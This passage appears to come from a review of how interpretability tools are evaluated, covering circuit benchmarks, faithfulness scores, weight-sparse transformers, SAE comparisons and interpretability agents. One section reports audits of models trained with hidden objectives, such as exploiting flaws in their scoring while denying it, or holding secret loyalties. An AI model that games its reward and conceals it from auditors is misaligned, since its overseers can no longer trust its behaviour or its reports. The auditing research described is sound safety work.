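Most tools for finding circuits give every connection, or edge, an importance score. Researchers can compare these scores with the true circuit by calculating the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a tool gives two true edges scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three false edges scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The true edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false edge, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

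Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC, which tests edges by removing them and keeps those whose removal matters, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. A randomly chosen ACDC result would score higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which used circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between these methods. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients instead of measuring it, did poorly. A version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

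The way the researchers trained the networks may explain some of this ranking. The gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until no errors were left, and this could have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues describe the collection as a worst-case test, arguing that a tool that fails on such small networks won't give faithful results on large ones. This claim seems too strong if a tool can fail here for a reason that doesn't apply to a normally trained model. A tool's success on these networks is also limited evidence, since each network does only one task and a language model does many.

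### When a faithfulness score prefers the wrong circuit

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores they use when they don't know the answer. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, started from reference circuits for ten InterpBench networks and for four tasks that pretrained language models perform. They made alternative circuits of the same size by swapping some of each circuit's parts for parts outside it. They scored all the circuits for faithfulness, which was how closely their output probabilities matched the intact model's. On separate prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. A faithfulness score misranks two circuits if the one with the higher score agrees with the model less often.

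Misranking depended heavily on what replaced the activations outside the circuit. In one InterpBench network, faithfulness misranked 72% of the comparisons between the known circuit and a rival when zeros replaced those activations. In the misranked comparisons, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the other, on average. With activations from other prompts instead of zeros, faithfulness misranked 1% of the same comparisons, and the differences were tiny. This contrast is partly due to the benchmark, because InterpBench networks learned their circuits while activations were swapped between prompts, and they may depend on constants that zeros remove.

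The results for pretrained models are harder to dismiss. Geng and colleagues collected circuits that four automatic methods had found for the four tasks, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, even when they replaced the rest of the network's activations with those from other prompts. They attribute this to the replacement changing the inputs that the circuit receives. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed 96 of 100 misrankings, which supports their explanation, although they had selected these 100 cases.

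Their standard for the "better" circuit isn't ground truth either, because it measures answers rather than steps and also runs each circuit with the rest of the network replaced. Some disagreement is to be expected, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. Still, having the highest faithfulness score is by itself a weak reason to prefer a circuit to a close rival.

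### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make trained networks simple enough to read directly. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary (dense) models that predict code equally well.

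One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, an early layer writes one signal that a quotation mark is present and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine edges. Its four main components have 41 edges in total, so the researchers could nearly have found the circuit without knowing the task.

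Nobody designed these circuits, so they are not known answers in the way a compiled program is. The evidence that the researchers understood them comes from predictions. In another task, the model must close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. It appears to measure depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A nested list with two open brackets in eight tokens averages 0.25, so the model correctly writes two brackets. With the same two brackets in 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the model should wrongly write one.

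Gao and colleagues found that the full model fails on long nested lists, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment can make it treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This is good evidence for the account of bracket counting, because the researchers used it to predict unexpected errors and then observed them.

The method has not made large models readable. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, they could only partly interpret the individual components. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the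 nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. A tool may therefore succeed on a weight-sparse model because that model is unusually easy to explain.

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They call these results preliminary, and steering the dense model this way doesn't show that it follows the same steps as the sparse one.

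### A shared benchmark for different tools

Separate studies use different models, tasks and scores, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests several methods on the same problems. SAEBench, some of whose tests Chanin found unreliable, compares only SAEs, while MIB also includes methods that don't use them.

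One half of the benchmark is about finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues measure circuit faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. One score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards circuits that promote the right answer. The other is the area between the curve and 1, the value for the full model:

$$\text{distance from the model} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

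where *f*(*C*ₖ) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share *k* of the edges. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.6 improves the first score but worsens the second. Attribution patching with gradients averaged over several steps did best overall. On arithmetic in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its distance from the model was 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On difficult science questions, the best method only reached 0.18.

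Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a known circuit for the task with Mary and John. The highest AUROC any method reached on it was 0.81. Measuring each edge's effect exactly, by patching, gave only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random circuits. Yet exact patching had the best score of any method on the same task in GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true circuit. The researchers ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests edges one at a time, so it can miss the effects of several together. The two results come from different networks, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the scoring.

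The other half of the benchmark covers finding a single variable. A person adding 17 + 25 would carry a 1, but adding 30 + 47 involves no carrying. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carried digit, she can copy the value stored there from the second sum into the first, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

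The table compares four ways of choosing what to swap, with scores averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search trains new directions for the variable. "Neurons" are the plain entries of the activation. A trained mask selects which neurons to swap, and the same procedure selects SAE latents.

| Variable and model | Trained directions | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
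| Position of the right option in science questions, Gemma 2 | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the right option in questions about colours, Llama 3.1 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Country of a city, Gemma 2 | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

SAE latents generally did no better than neurons, and in these cases they did worse. This is a serious result for SAEs, because their main purpose is to provide better units than neurons. But the test requires someone to name the variable beforehand and supply examples of it, and SAEs are meant partly for situations where nobody can. The trained directions have a further advantage because training optimised them for the score used in the test.

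The benchmark's variables are also guesses about how the models work. All the methods did badly on addition, and those on Gemma scored at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carried digit, in which case a low score is correct. The digit might instead be stored in a form that linear methods can't find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods later substantially improved scores on this half of the benchmark. Since Sutter and colleagues showed that nonlinear maps can fit an algorithm to a random network, these methods also need to be tested on a random network before the gains count as discoveries.

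### Models with planted behaviour

A more realistic test is to plant a behaviour in a large model and ask people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the goal of exploiting flaws in its scoring system and trained it not to admit this. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, using SAEs, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal. AI agents later looked for the same goal with the help of NLAs.

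The three successful teams could look inside the model and read its training data, while the fourth could do neither. Reading the data may have helped as much as looking inside the model, or more, so the result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it is sometimes taken to be. A comparison that isolates the value of the internal tools would give two groups the same data and let only one use the tools. The tests of NLAs came closer to this, and the benefit of using NLAs disappeared when a simple search of the relevant data could find the answer.

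*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalties and excessive deference to the user, and has an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and collected the replies. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent, apparently because it used their output poorly. An auditing score therefore depends on both the tool and the investigator.

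Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow subject leaves a strong trace in its activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Comparing the model's activations before and after this training was enough to reveal the subject. The trace became much weaker when they mixed ordinary text into the training data. A tool might find a planted goal by detecting this trace, but miss a goal that developed gradually during normal training.

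### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers can also give a tool a practical task and compare it with the simplest method that might work, rather than asking whether it finds the right mechanism. Three studies tested SAEs this way in 2025, and none of the results favoured SAEs.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on conditions where sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might be expected to help, such as few examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Probes on SAE latents did best on some datasets, but with so many datasets, some wins are likely by chance. To test whether SAE probes improved results overall, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding SAE probes gave no consistent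 improvement.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A single SAE latent did much worse. Combining about 20 latents worked on familiar requests but was clearly less accurate on unfamiliar ones, the ones a safety monitor most needs to catch. The team then reduced its work on SAEs.

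*AxBench* compared ways of detecting a concept and of steering a model towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any method that changed its activations. Taking the difference between the average activations with and without the concept was among the best detection methods. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Mueller and colleagues cite this result as consistent with their own.

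All these tasks specify a concept in advance, which suits the simpler methods. The results are strong evidence against using an SAE where a labelled dataset or a prompt would be enough, but they provide much less evidence about whether SAEs are useful for forming hypotheses.

### Usefulness or full mechanism

These comparisons have contributed to a disagreement about what interpretability is for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from the Google DeepMind team, argues that researchers should judge their work by progress on measurable tasks connected to safety, and should try simple methods first. A convincing but false account of a model usually won't help with such a task, so researchers can detect the mistake without knowing the true mechanism.

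Gao and colleagues hold the more ambitious view that the ultimate goal is to understand a model's computations completely. In the bracket circuit, for example, the mechanism made it possible to predict that the model would fail on long lists, which tests on short lists would have missed. Choosing a tool for its success on today's tasks does not provide such warnings about untested cases. But complete mechanisms are so far available only for small circuits, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

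How much evidence an explanation needs depends on how someone intends to use it. A monitor for harmful requests only needs to beat the alternatives on realistic requests, including new ones. If an auditor wants to argue that a model will behave safely in situations she can't test, she needs evidence about the mechanism as well as success on the tested tasks.

### Agents that may remember the answer

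Researchers increasingly use AI agents to do interpretability work, and often test them by checking whether they can reproduce published findings. *MechRL* (2026), for example, counts how many components of published circuits an automated method recovers. The justification is that people found those components independently, so agreement suggests that the method has captured the real mechanism. But a published circuit can be incomplete, so it is not a known answer. Wang and colleagues' own tests showed that their circuit for the task with Mary and John left out part of the mechanism.

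When the agent is a language model, it may also have been trained on the paper that reports the known answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. The agent designed experiments, such as patching and examining attention, and described what each component did. Its descriptions often agreed with the published ones. The researchers then asked Claude about the circuit for the task with Mary and John without letting it run any experiments. It listed the attention heads by layer and number and described their functions.

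This was not obvious from the agent's reports. The agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and made mistakes. GPT-5, which judged whether the descriptions matched, also showed signs of remembering the paper. For another task, Claude did not recall the published circuit but could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

To find out whether the agent was relying on its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results. They mixed each true result with a scrambled version:

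$$\text{reported result} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{true result} + \alpha \times \text{scrambled result}$$

Accuracy hardly changed until α exceeded 0.7, then fell sharply. An agent that only recited the paper would do equally well at any value of α, so the experiments did matter. This test can't show whether the agent saw the pattern through the noise below 0.7 or used its memory to fill in what the noise had hidden.

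The agent can be right when it disagrees with the published account. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

One proposed test needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Researchers used this to score groups of heads on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean that heads are more interchangeable within a group than between groups. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the groups from the original papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged close to zero. The test can show that the heads in a group belong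 together, but not that the agent has described their function correctly.

New networks with known mechanisms would be a better test of the descriptions, because the agent could not recall the mechanisms from a paper. The mechanisms should also be hard to guess from the task. For example, a researcher could compile two networks that compute XOR by the two different formulas given earlier, and ask the agent to explain each. If it gives the same explanation for both, it has described only the task.
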